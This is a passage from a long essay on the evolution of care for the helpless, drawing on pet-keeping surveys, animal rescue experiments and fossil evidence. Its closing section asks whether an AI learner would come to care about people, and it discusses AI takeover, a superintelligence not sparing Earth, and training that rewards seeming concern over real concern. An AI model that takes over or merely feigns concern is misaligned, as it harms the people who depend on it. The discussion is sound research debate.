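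Parental care is universal, so if it explains pet-keeping, we might expect affection for pets to be common everywhere. Herzog reports a survey by Gray and Young (2011) of 60 mostly small-scale societies. People lived with dogs in 53 of these societies but regarded them as pets in only 22. They fed dogs adequately and let them indoors in seven, played with them in three, and regularly beat them in 13. Herzog concludes that people have some inborn attraction to infantile animals but largely copy pet-keeping from one another.

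He supports this with records of 52 million pedigree puppies in the United States. Annual Irish setter registrations rose from 2,526 in 1961 to 61,549 in 1974, and ten years later had fallen to 7 per cent of that peak. Dalmatian registrations increased fivefold in the eight years after Disney re-released *101 Dalmatians* in 1985. Popular breeds were no better behaved than others and tended to have more inherited diseases.

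These figures show that fashion strongly affects which dog people choose. They are much weaker evidence about why people want a dog, since people could copy each other's choice of dog without having learned from each other to want one. The survey of societies is more relevant, but an ethnographer who never mentions people playing with dogs may not have been interested in dogs. Chira and colleagues treated such omissions as missing information. Of the 77 societies with enough information, 32 both cared for dogs and mistreated them.

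The British biologist John Bradshaw takes nearly the opposite view to Herzog's, arguing in a Sun Journal interview, *Why do we love pets?* (2018), that pet-keeping is part of human nature. Longreads' *The way we treat our pets is more paleolithic than medieval* (2018) points out that many hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers kept pets before they could have picked up the habit from the West. Most of these pets were wild animals that people had caught young and tamed. An account from 1877 describes Munduruku women in Brazil breastfeeding puppies and keeping them in hammocks with the children, an especially clear case of parental care for another species.

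An instinct that needs the right setting would also produce wide variation in how people treat animals. People might feel tender towards a puppy anywhere, but act on the feeling only where they can feed the animal and do not need to eat it. A hunter who spared every young animal out of pity would go hungry. Herzog reports that in New Guinea, people sometimes broke the legs of captured animals to stop them escaping before they could be eaten.

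Culture may affect how people feel about animals as well as how they treat them. Amici, Waterman and colleagues (2019), in *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu*, found that how well people read dogs' emotions depends on the culture they grew up in. On Batson's account, someone who cannot tell that a dog is frightened will feel no concern for it, however strong their parental instinct.

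Researchers could separate the two explanations by following people whose circumstances changed but whose customs did not, or the reverse. Historical change does not separate them. The word "pet" became more than five times as common in American books between 1947 and 2000, far too quickly for genetic change, but Americans were growing richer as well as copying their neighbours. The variation does rule out a reflex that makes people care for any animal with big eyes. Culture seems to strongly influence which animals people allow themselves to love, and parental care remains a good explanation of what they then feel.

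### Adoption by other animals

The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams writes in *In Case You Missed It…* that people's love of baby animals is spillover from mechanisms that serve human relationships, and that porcupines do not seem to enjoy looking at chicks. This is a problem for the by-product view, because all mammals care for their young, and if parental care misfires easily, wild mammals should often adopt infants of other species.

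In 2014, Herzog could find only one published case resembling pet-keeping among free-ranging primates. In 2004, researchers in Brazil found a group of capuchin monkeys looking after an infant marmoset, a much smaller monkey of a different genus. The researchers named her Fortunata and watched the group for 14 months. Two females in succession were her main carers, and the capuchins carried her, played with her and often fed her. The group had no known custom of keeping marmosets that these capuchins could have copied, and nothing in Herzog's account suggests that she was any use to them.

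Chimpanzees, which are much closer relatives of humans, have treated other animals worse. Young chimpanzees in one group caught a small antelope and played with it so roughly that it died within 15 minutes. In another case, other chimpanzees beat a hyrax, a rabbit-sized mammal, to death before a female groomed it and carried it for more than an hour.

Attachments between species are much easier to find where people provide the food. Fortunata's group received food every day, as part of a project to attract tourists. In an experiment from 1930, six of 18 kittens raised with rats became strongly attached to them. Young rhesus monkeys that had lived with dogs for several months nearly always chose their own dog over a strange dog or another monkey. The kittens and monkeys were not raising infants, but they show that humans are not the only animals that can bond with another species.

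Such care may therefore depend partly on a reliable food supply, in monkeys as in people. A wild mother who is short of food can seldom feed another youngster, and a hungry predator that finds a stray infant will usually eat it.

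## Disabled and sick people: when the recipient does not look like an infant

Babies have every feature on Lorenz's list, and many dogs have some of them. The disabled brother, whose sister turns him in bed, has a beard, a deep voice, and the long face and weight of a forty-year-old man. An account based on infant-like looks doesn't explain why anyone would feel tender towards him. Some visible disabilities even seem to make people keep their distance, so whatever makes people care for disabled adults may have to overcome an urge to avoid them.

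### Disability and the fear of infection

Park, Faulkner and Schaller (2003), in *Evolved disease-avoidance processes and contemporary anti-social behavior*, proposed that this urge comes from a defence against infection. Contagious diseases often change how people look or move, and ancestral humans who kept away from anyone with such signs would have been infected less often. But many harmless conditions also change how people look or move. Avoiding a healthy person usually does little harm, while approaching a contagious one can be fatal, so selection should favour a defence that reacts too often. It might react to a missing arm even when the observer knows it isn't contagious.

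The same reasoning about unequal errors explained why a parent might do best to feed every infant that cries nearby, and so predicted too much care. In this case it predicts too much avoidance. A disabled adult could set off both responses by mistake.

The original evidence was weak. *Prehistoric dangers and contemporary prejudices* (Schaller, Park and Faulkner, 2003) summarises two studies. In the first, people who felt more vulnerable to disease were less likely to have disabled friends, but the correlation was only −0.26, so either measure accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. The second used reaction times to measure how closely people associated disability with disease. The association was stronger in people who were more averse to germs among participants of European heritage, but not among those from East Asian cultures, which have traditionally put less emphasis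 on germs. Schaller and colleagues called the results "very preliminary".

Later experiments suggest that the avoidance is real but small. In *Behavioral avoidance of contagious and non-contagious adults*, LoBue, Kim and colleagues (2022) let people choose between two workstations that others had just used. They found strong evidence that people avoided the seat of someone with cold symptoms, and some evidence that they avoided the seat of someone with crutches and an orthopaedic boot.

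*Social comfort and attractiveness perception* (2025) reports four experiments with computer-generated figures, some of which had a missing or artificial arm. In the first two, the arm made no difference to how comfortable people said they would feel with the figure. In the third, 51 students in virtual reality moved each figure to the nearest distance that felt comfortable for a conversation. They placed figures with two ordinary arms 1.62 metres away on average, and figures with a missing arm 1.71 metres away. In the fourth, 201 people gave the figure with two ordinary arms an average comfort rating of 5.98 out of 7, and the figure with a missing arm 5.60.

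If fear of infection caused this discomfort, the people who worried most about germs should have felt it most, but the three experiments that measured this worry found no such link. In *The smoke-detector principle of pathogen avoidance*, van Leeuwen, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) tested the underlying idea by measuring how readily 1,450 Americans mistook healthy people for sick ones. This tendency was linked to prejudice against only one of the four groups they asked about, and the link was no longer significant once they controlled for a possible confounder. They also point out that the 2003 studies were too small to be reliable. People may instead keep their distance from a disabled stranger because of stigma or fear of saying the wrong thing.

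An extra nine centimetres of distance in a conversation would not stop anyone from helping. But much of the sister's care for her brother involves touch, and *Disease-avoidance processes and stigmatization* (2013) found that an amputated leg made people especially uncomfortable about physical contact. Her long relationship with him probably helps. *Behavioral Immune Trade-Offs* (Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues, 2020) found in three studies of 1,694 Americans that people are less bothered by potentially infectious contact when it is with someone they value. If discomfort about disability is also weaker toward people we value, disabled and sick adults will get most of their hands-on care from people who already valued them, which no account based on a stranger's first glance would predict.

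### Babies with a cleft lip

Cleft lip makes it possible to study a baby's looks separately from his need for care. It affects about one baby in 700. It changes the mouth and sometimes the nose, but not the big eyes, high forehead or round cheeks. A baby with a cleft needs at least as much care as any other, and often more, because clefts can make feeding difficult.

In *The Effect of Cleft Lip on Adults' Responses to Faces*, Parsons, Young and colleagues (2011) showed 40 adults photographs of 38 babies without a cleft lip and 25 with one. Participants rated the babies with a cleft as less attractive and pressed keys to remove them from the screen sooner, especially when the cleft was severe. Because participants might simply have thought it rude to stare, the researchers showed another 43 people photographs of dogs and cats, some with cleft lips, since staring at an animal is less likely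 to seem rude. The cleft had much the same effect.

A cleft lip also weakens the orbitofrontal cortex's early response to a baby's face. Other measures of brain activity are less consistent. Hahn, Riedelsheimer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of cleft lip on visual scanning and neural processing*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 students without children. A signal that reflects how the brain registers the structure of a face was larger for babies with a cleft, although an earlier study had found it smaller. A slightly later signal, sensitive to how typical a face looks, was smaller in both studies. The students rated the babies with a cleft 2.87 out of 5 for cuteness and the other babies 3.60. They were also quicker to look at the mouths of babies with a cleft and slower to look at their eyes.

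These results fit poorly with Lorenz's account, because the babies' faces still had most of the features on his list. Adults seem to respond to whether the whole face looks as a baby's should, as well as to the size of its parts. The results also fit poorly with the idea that need alone produces tenderness, since these babies needed no less than the others. But ratings and key presses measure first reactions. Hahn and colleagues cite research in which mothers were less responsive to babies with facial differences, and note that signs of poor health are among the most common reasons for abandoning infants across history. Most parents of a baby with a cleft lip nevertheless raise the child, so the first reaction cannot decide whether they do.

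### Vulnerability in place of a face

Defenders of the by-product view can argue that the parental mechanism responds to more than a baby face. The Dutch psychologist Anton Dijker argues in *A Theory of Vulnerability-Based Morality* (2014) that it responds to signs that someone is vulnerable, meaning unable to protect or look after themselves. Big eyes and a small body matter because they are good signs of vulnerability, and a paralysed arm or an old man's unsteady walk can have the same effect. McDougall had made a similar point about feebleness in children.

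Preston's account also requires visible distress, which the brother seldom shows. Dijker's version relies on vulnerability, which lasts, so it can explain why tenderness towards him might last too.

The revised account also fits Batson's experiment with Kayla, in which readers felt least concern for the student, who was best able to manage by herself. Carers often speak to frail old people in the high, slow voice that adults use with babies, which many old people find demeaning. This habit is hard to explain if carers only judge that someone needs help, and easier to explain if helplessness triggers part of a response that evolved for infants.

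Researchers can test such a broad trigger only if they measure vulnerability separately from tenderness, for instance by whether a person can move, eat and call for help unaided, and then predict who will arouse tenderness. If two men are in equal pain and a helper could relieve both equally well, the one less able to help himself should arouse more tenderness.

Researchers could also look for signs that the response is parental. Pictures of kittens and puppies made people less interested in short-term sexual relationships. If reading about a paralysed man had the same effect, that would support the revised account, because general sympathy for people in need would not predict it. If reading about him only made people kinder, there would be little reason to call the response parental.

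Vulnerability does not always produce care. Fraudsters look for confused old people, and a soldier may kill a wounded enemy because the enemy cannot fight back. Dijker's theory therefore needs further conditions, such as the absence of fear or hostility. It also needs one to explain how people respond to the babies with a cleft lip. A defender can say that the cleft triggers avoidance, which cancels some of the tenderness. This is reasonable because there is separate evidence of avoidance, but two opposing responses of unknown strength can be made to fit almost any result.

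The revision explains more than Lorenz's list, which cannot explain care for the brother. But psychologists already knew that people care for disabled adults when they widened the trigger to include such adults, so this care is weak evidence for the revision. The revision needs to pass tests like the two above.

### Rats and mice that help adults

If vulnerability or distress triggers care, other mammals should sometimes help adults that look nothing like their young. The experiment in which rats freed strangers of a familiar strain was a variation of one in *Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011), where a rat could free its cagemate from a tube. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube, usually after about a week. Only 5 of 40 learned to open it when it was empty or held a toy, or when a cagemate was loose behind a screen.

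The researchers tried to exclude selfish reasons for opening the tube. The free rat might want company, so they arranged for the trapped rat to escape into a separate arena. Nine rats that had already learned to open the tube kept opening it for about a month. Habit alone does not explain this, because the same rats gradually stopped opening an empty tube. Other rats were given two tubes, one holding their cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. They opened both equally quickly, and in about half the trials they left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

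The trapped animals were adults, so the free rats did not need the shape or smell of a pup to prompt them to help. Their motive is less clear. Trapped rats sometimes give alarm calls, which were heard in 15 per cent of recordings made with a rat in the tube, compared with 3 to 5 per cent when the tube was empty or held a toy. A free rat might open the door because its companion's fear makes it uncomfortable. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Only a motive to end the trapped rat's distress would resemble empathic concern, and the researchers accept that nobody can prove what an animal's motive is.

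Mice will also attend to an animal that shows no distress. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (2025), Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues describe how mice treated an anaesthetised companion. They sniffed and groomed it, then licked and bit at its mouth and often pulled its tongue out. This helped to open its airway, and the unconscious mouse came round sooner. A second team, including Weizhe Hong, reported similar behaviour that year.

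An unconscious mouse doesn't struggle or call, so its companion can hardly be responding to its fear. This fits Dijker's view that lasting vulnerability prompts care better than Preston's view that visible distress does. But the companion may find a motionless mouse strange or alarming, and keep prodding it until it moves. The behaviour helps the recipient either way, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether the helper wants it to recover. The mice did much the same to dead companions, which attention could not help, so the response has a wider actual domain than benefit to the recipient can explain.

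A freed rat or a mouse that wakes up can be useful again within minutes, so neither experiment tests care for someone who, like the brother, cannot repay it. Both kinds of helper also did more for companions they knew. A tendency to revive the animals it lives with could easily have benefited the helper, through kinship or safety in numbers, without any parental mechanism. The experiments show that help for adults needs no infant-like cue, but not that it continues when the adult will never recover.

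### Care inferred from bones

Some fossils suggest that prehistoric people cared for badly injured companions. The best known is Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man from a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan who lived more than 40,000 years ago. A blow had crushed the left side of his face, probably blinding his left eye. He had lost his right forearm, he limped, and bony growths in his ears had probably made him very hard of hearing. His bones had healed, so he lived for many years after his injuries. He died at about forty, which was old for a Neanderthal. Many writers conclude that others must have fed and protected him.

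Bones can show directly that someone survived, but we have to infer that others cared for him. In *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?* (1991), the anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler warned against making that inference too quickly. Archaeologists who infer compassion tend to assume that a disabled person could contribute nothing, although a man with one arm can gather plants, mind children or keep a fire going. They also tend to assume that everyone else was self-sufficient, when in any group many people are too young, old or ill to feed themselves. Even real help does not prove kindness, because a group can keep someone alive and still treat him badly.

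The Australian archaeologist Lorna Tilley developed a method that makes each step explicit. The researcher first describes the disease or injury and the conditions in which the person lived, then works out from medical knowledge which daily activities the person could not have managed. The researcher reconstructs what help involved only if the person must have needed it, and then asks what that help implies about the people who gave it.

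Tilley and Marc Oxenham (2011) applied this approach in *Survival against the odds* to a young man buried about 4,000 years ago at Man Bac in northern Vietnam. Several of his neck bones had fused, and he lived for about ten years paralysed from at least the waist down, with little use of his arms. Someone must have fed him, kept him clean and moved him often enough to prevent fatal pressure sores, much as the sister does for her brother. Dettwyler's objections have far less force here than against Shanidar 1, who could walk. But the man from Man Bac may have been healthy as a small child, and his carers were very probably his relatives.

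*The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde and colleagues, 2024) describes part of a Neanderthal child's skull from Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. The inner ear had several malformations that together are consistent with Down syndrome. They would have caused severe hearing loss and poor balance, yet the child lived to at least age six. The researchers argue that a mother in a mobile group could not have given so much care alone, and that others must have helped without expecting the child to repay them.

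The argument for shared care is plausible, but the diagnosis rests on one fragment of bone. The child also had a child's face and a mother, so ordinary parental care could explain much of the help it received. We cannot tell from an inner ear what the child might have contributed later, and many people with Down syndrome today hold jobs and help their families. The fossil is therefore better evidence for Hrdy's view that human relatives shared childcare than for care of adults who do not look like infants.

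### When nursing the sick pays

Care for the sick and injured may not need a parental explanation if most of them recover and can repay it. In *Illness, injury, and disability among Shiwiar forager-horticulturalists* (2004), the anthropologist Lawrence Sugiyama found that illness and injury often stopped the Shiwiar, who hunt, gather and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, from getting food. He argued that many more of them would have died if others had not fed them until they recovered. A hunter with an infected foot cannot feed anyone for weeks, but may then hunt for another twenty years.

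Suppose that nursing a sick companion takes 2 units of food and effort, and that a companion who recovers brings the helper 10 units of benefit over the following years. On average, the helper then gains from nursing whenever the chance of recovery is above one in five. If four in five patients recover, a helper who nurses everyone gets back an average of 8 units for every 2 used. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how Tooby and Cosmides's bankers could sensibly lend to someone who is bedridden and unlikely to repay them this week, because he is likely to do so over his lifetime.

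Some patients will never recover, and at first it may be impossible to tell which. With the same figures, abandoning someone who would have recovered forgoes a net gain of 8, while nursing someone who dies loses 2. Selection should therefore favour helpers who persist when the outlook is doubtful. Some care for the incurable would then be a by-product of exchange rather than of parental care. The healed bones of Shanidar 1 fit this explanation quite well, since his companions may have nursed a man who had been useful and became useful again.

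But care based on expected returns should fade as it becomes clear that a patient will not recover. Tooby and Cosmides's irreplaceable friend might still seem worth helping for a while, but the brother has never been able to repay his sister, and she has had decades to learn that he never will. If she were following a rule for nursing useful companions, she would have stopped long ago. Lifelong dependence is therefore the informative case, because it lacks the returns that could explain most other care for the sick.

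Other factors could still explain the sister's care for her brother. He once looked like any other baby, and his family may have become attached to him then. If attachment lasts after a child's face has changed, as it does in adoption, her care might have begun as a response to features he now lacks. She also grew up with him, and growing up together is one of the cues that make siblings help each other.

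A better test would be a volunteer who is unrelated to a profoundly disabled man, first meets him when he is forty, and knows that he will never improve. If feeding and washing him gradually makes her as tender and protective towards him as a foster carer becomes towards a baby, his dependence must be triggering the parental response that a baby's face was supposed to trigger. If she is conscientious but never develops these feelings, her care probably comes more from her principles than from that response.

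## Would an artificial learner come to care without being built to?

The rats that freed their cagemates and the woman who turns her brother in bed have brains that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. An artificial learner has no such ancestry. Its designers give it a reward function, a fixed rule for scoring outcomes, and it learns from experience what leads to reward. Suppose the reward function takes no account of anyone else's welfare. The learner might still develop care for those who cannot repay it if such care is convergent, but it probably won't if such care is contingent on the particulars of mammalian or human history.

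### The case that kindness was an accident

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, American researchers who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argue for contingency in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. They guess that human ancestors had to predict one another, largely to tell friends from people who were about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but each ancestor's brain worked much like everyone else's, so natural selection could reuse it as a template for imagining other people's thoughts and feelings. The imagining was never fully separate from a person's own feelings, so picturing someone else's pain hurt a little.

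They argue that an AI cannot use this shortcut because it has no toes, no nerves that signal pain, and no humanlike brain to use as a template. It has to learn about people as it would learn about anything else unlike itself.

They also think human kindness is broad because selection shaped it early. Friendship, romantic love and family love evolved before human ancestors were clever enough to work out explicitly whom it benefited them to help, and these feelings blurred into general goodwill. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, another page of the supplement, adds that early humans had limited ability to deceive one another or keep track of who was related to whom. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might instinctively distinguish someone who shares 50 per cent of their ancestry from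 someone who shares 12.5 per cent, and feel no goodwill towards anyone else.

Cultural accidents also played a part. Yudkowsky and Soares think that slavery ended partly because Christians believed God had made all people equal, and that this belief may have spread because it obliged Christians to convert foreigners. Gregory of Nyssa's failure to persuade anyone suggests that the belief was not enough by itself and that much else had to go right, which makes the outcome look more accidental. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think AI is less likely to care than aliens are.

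Soares had made a similar case in 2022, with more emphasis on alternatives to kindness. He argued that selection favoured kindness for its effects, such as winning allies, and that a mind might get the same effects from a reputation for honesty or from letting others inspect its reasoning. The supplement compares this with a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without soft skin or blood.

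This account of early humans is plausible but untested, and its proponents say the real history is probably more complicated and may begin long before primates. The experiments on rodents suggest that it does. Mice comfort stressed companions, and rats free trapped ones, without anything like the politics of a human tribe. If those behaviours share an origin with human concern, the need to spot traitors did not produce that concern, though it may have changed it.

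### If parental care is the root

Parental care plays only a small part in this account. Yudkowsky had given it a larger one in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), suggesting that sympathy might have begun with a mother's love for her children or a brother's love for a sibling, and later spread to allies. The argument changes if sympathy began with parental care.

Imagining other minds becomes less important, because a gull can feed a chick without imagining what it is like to be one, and an adult's mind is a poor guide to a newborn's. The gull needs some way to detect a chick and some motive to feed it. A machine could in principle have both without toes or nerves, so the lack of a humanlike brain matters less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

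Difficulty in tracking kinship becomes more important. Exact kinship instincts would require reliable signs of kinship as well as the ability to calculate relatedness. Even an alien brilliant at mathematics would have to infer kinship from cues, as gulls and people do, so selection might still leave its parental response broad.

The parental account also fits care for people who cannot repay it better than the alliance account does. Goodwill that began with alliances should be weakest towards the disabled brother, who could never help in return, whereas a response that began with infants should be strong towards anyone helpless. But parental care need not become general kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that lions are attentive parents, yet routinely kill other lions' cubs.

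If care for those who cannot repay it grew out of parental care, it looks less like a fluke of human history. Fish, frogs, birds and mammals all include species that look after their young, and many of these lineages evolved the habit separately. Alien species with helpless offspring might well have evolved it too. An artificial learner is less likely to develop such care. Developers can train AI systems together on tasks that reward cooperation, which recreates something like an alliance, but ordinary training gives a learner no young whose survival it depends on. Developers could try to build in a parental response, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed, but the learner would then care because someone had built it to.

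### How concern might spread by itself

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that a learner with a purely selfish reward function, and none of this history, may come to value other people's good and bad experiences simply because of how it generalises. This requires no reasoning about ethics, unlike Singer's route to impartial concern, which depends on argument.

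A brain has only a limited set of built-in rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but it has to choose between countless situations, most of which it has never met. It therefore needs to learn to estimate a new situation's value, meaning how rewarding it will be. It bases this estimate on its internal description of the situation. Researchers picture these descriptions as points in a space, with similar situations close together. Millidge argues that "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" will be close together in this space because both involve the concept of being hurt. A learner with entirely separate concepts for itself and for others would need about twice the storage and twice the data. If the two descriptions are close, some of the value the learner attaches to one should spread to the other.

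Suppose, for example, that a learner describes events with features that are either on or off. When someone hugs it, five features come on. Three describe a hug (say, arms, closeness and a smile) and two mark the event as happening to the learner. It estimates an event's value by adding the weights of the features that are on. Each hug it receives brings a reward of 1, and because the five features always come on together, the learner divides the credit equally and gives each a weight of 0.2. When it later sees someone hug another person, only the three hug features come on, so it values the event at 0.6, even though its reward function gives no reward for other people's hugs.

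Millidge draws several predictions from the theory. Empathy should be common in animals that learn this way, and he cites rats that stop pulling a lever for food if the lever also shocks another rat. People should feel more for those who resemble them, because more of the description is the same. Larger, more capable learners may have wider empathy, though they may also draw finer distinctions.

The evidence on the last two is mixed. People tend to favour their own group. But in Batson's study, readers felt least for the injured student, whom they thought most like themselves, and in Burkart's comparison, larger-brained primates gave slightly less. Neither study measured how similar two descriptions are inside a brain, so neither refutes Millidge, but both suggest that something besides resemblance to oneself strongly affects who receives care.

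He also says the argument should fail for AIXI, an idealised agent that theorists use to study perfect decision-making, because it can work out the value of any situation exactly without estimating it from similar ones. AIXI would understand people's minds extremely well but feel nothing for them. A practical AI would have to estimate, so its concern might spread to people, but only if it represented their experiences as similar to its own. Training on human writing might make those representations more similar, though running in a data centre without a body that can be hurt might keep them different.

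### What experience does to the spread

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning might inform AI safety, thinks the argument leaves out the learning that follows. *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) compares tofu with feta, which looks similar. A child who loves tofu may like the look of her first piece of feta. But adults have separate opinions about the two foods, because they have tasted both and learned the difference.

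He thinks the same must happen with people. "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" share a concept, but only the first involves the learner chewing and becoming less hungry. Any learner that predicts the world well has to represent this difference, and can then attach different values to the two events. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But if the reward comes from the touch itself, watching a hug brings none, and the baby will soon learn to value it less.

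The learner in the hug example shows how quickly. After each event, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward it actually received:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The 0.1 is the learning rate, the share of the error that each experience corrects. The estimate for another person's hug starts at 0.6 and the reward is 0, so the estimate falls by a tenth each time, first to 0.54 and then to 0.486. After 20 hugs it is 0.6 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.07.

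Now suppose the learner also has an innate detector, a circuit that gives a reward of 0.6 whenever someone nearby gets a hug. The estimate of 0.6 is now correct, so it stays the same however many hugs the learner sees. The last column of the table shows a learner that has the detector but starts with no interest in other people's hugs.

| Hugs seen | No detector, starting at 0.6 | Detector, starting at 0.6 | Detector, starting at 0 |
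|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

After 40 hugs, the learner's starting estimate hardly matters. A learner with the detector values other people's hugs even if none of the value of its own hugs spread to them. Without the detector, a learner has almost stopped valuing other people's hugs by then, even if much of that value spread to them at first.

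The table has separate estimates for the learner's own hugs and other people's. In the version with five features, the learner has to shift weight from the three that all hugs share to the two that mark a hug as its own. Every hug it receives in the meantime raises the shared weights again, so the correction takes longer. The final estimates are still the same, 1 for the learner's own hugs and 0 for everyone else's.

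Some spread could last longer than this. Byrnes says he still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. He suggests that tensing up needlessly does so little harm that there is little reason for the brain to correct it, even if only one flinch in about 50 protects him. The gulls' behaviour had the same explanation, that one kind of error does much more harm than the other. But six weeks of night feeds do the carer far too much harm to escape correction for this reason.

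An AI may also stop learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, contrasts animals, which learn continuously, with language models that run on fixed weights (*The space of minds*). If developers froze the learner that has no detector after five hugs, its estimate would stay at 0.35. Concern that spread by accident could survive in this way, but only if training had seldom covered the situations in which it appears. Developers who later trained the AI on those situations might remove the concern without noticing.

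### Why affection for puppies survives

Innate detectors may help explain how a man can adore a puppy for years while knowing that it is not his child. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes these detectors as crude circuits that respond to simple patterns of shape and movement and don't improve as a person learns more. A circuit that evolved to detect venomous spiders will also react to harmless spiders and centipedes. If humans have a similar detector for infants, big eyes and clumsy movements might set it off in any species.

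The owner then gets a real reward each time the puppy stumbles towards him. He expects the puppy to be delightful, and it is. Learning corrects only the gap between a value estimate and the reward that follows, and here there is no gap. If this is an error by the standard of natural selection, the error is in the reward function, which his experience cannot change. Knowing that the puppy is a dog improves his predictions about what it will eat, but it doesn't change the reward that the detector triggers.

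A detector that worked only on sight would not explain why an owner worries about his dog while at work. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes discusses such cases using another spider example. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could feel better by closing their eyes. He proposes that the brain also learns which thoughts accompany the detector's signal, and that those thoughts can then trigger the reward or punishment themselves. Similar learning might explain how the sister's tenderness outlasted her brother's baby face. If the thought of him became linked to the signal when he was small, it could still produce the signal after his baby features had gone. Byrnes does not discuss such a case, and nobody has tested the idea.

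He also points out that a dislike of seeing others suffer can make people look away instead of helping. He thinks people keep attending to a suffering friend partly because they enjoy feeling that others would admire them for it. An innate reward of this kind may therefore explain why the brother's discomfort troubles his sister without fully explaining why she stays.

Byrnes proposes a general circuit rather than a specifically parental one. It signals that an animal is thinking about another member of its species, which leads to compassion for friends and spite towards enemies. He calls the details speculative, but guesses that the signal might arise in a group of cells in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. Sun, Hong and colleagues later found that mice use this area both to care for pups and to comfort adults. The match shows that a built-in source of reward for helping others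 need not be hypothetical, but it does not confirm his theory, since he chose the area because researchers already knew it was involved in social behaviour.

When Byrnes put his objection to Millidge, Millidge accepted much of it. He replied that people do lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience. Where they keep it, he thinks the brain detects the early signs of shared feeling and responds with a real reward or punishment, which might make a friend's happiness pleasant and a rival's unpleasant. He now presents the spread of value as something that evolution, or an AI's designers, could build on.

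The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both argue that a learner will understand others partly by analogy with itself, and that lasting concern needs a continuing source of reward. Evolution gave mammals such a source. An artificial learner would have one only if its designers provided it or its training happened to reward helping.

Training often does reward helping, because people give high ratings to systems that seem considerate. But raters can reward only what they see, and either real concern or skill at seeming concerned can produce considerate behaviour. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes how training strengthens whichever mechanism most easily produces the rewarded behaviour. The two argue that natural selection favoured real concern because about 750 megabytes of DNA had to describe a whole brain,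 which left no room for a complete guide to when deceit is safe. Making people care about their friends was a simple way to make them look like good friends. A large AI model can store vastly more patterns of behaviour, so the simple solution may be less necessary.

### Whether a little kindness would survive

The American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a more modest claim. He thinks it quite plausible that AI systems that took over would care slightly about weaker creatures, enough to take trivial trouble on their behalf, as humans do. Humans kill cows for food, but they also spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Christiano does not expect an AI to love people, and he thinks an AI takeover would carry about an even chance of billions of deaths.

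His main reason is that minds with many mixed preferences have many chances to include a kind one. If each preference independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of favouring the weak, the chance that a mind with a thousand preferences has at least one that does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With five thousand preferences, it is over 99 per cent. Competition would do little to remove such a preference, because acting on it takes so few resources.

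He also uses the list of accidents against Soares and Yudkowsky. If ten separate quirks each made humans a little kinder, kindness has many possible sources, and a different mind will have quirks of its own. He doesn't think it matters much if human kindness is parental care that misfired, since training an AI to please people could misfire in a similar way.

The figures assume that the preferences are independent. If they all come from one training process that never rewards concern for the weak, a thousand preferences may be little more likely than one to include it. Christiano accepts that correlation between preferences weakens the argument. He also finds persuasive the opposing argument that evolution gave humans their kindness while they were still fairly unintelligent, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could remove any kindness that got in the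 way.

Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would spare the Earth just because doing so took little of its energy. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* calculates that a machine capturing all the Sun's energy would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving the Earth its sunlight. That is the same share as $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault does not send people $77 just because he can afford it. But a machine that gave even a millionth of its energy to weaker creatures would be giving more than 2,000 times what the Earth's sunlight requires. The comparison shows that the machine would still need a motive, which Christiano would not dispute, but it gives no reason to think the machine would lack one.

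In the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* replies that a slight concern could easily take the wrong form. People who love nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive. A machine fond of humans might likewise alter them to suit its tastes, or grant all their wishes, even fatal ones. Christiano answers that this makes kindness sound stranger than it is, because ordinary people try something else when they see that their help is unwelcome. During their exchange, Soares moved slightly towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people alive, though perhaps in a form they would hate.

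Christiano's answer works best for recipients who can object, and the brother cannot tell anyone that a new routine frightens him. His sister knows because she has watched his face for decades and cares about what she sees. Someone who cared about him only slightly might never look closely enough to notice.

### Knowing what someone needs

Millidge's argument relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world lends itself to some concepts more than others, so different learners will tend to arrive at the same ones. The concept "tree", for example, compactly summarises a lot about leaves, shade and firewood, and any learner that has to predict those things does better with it.

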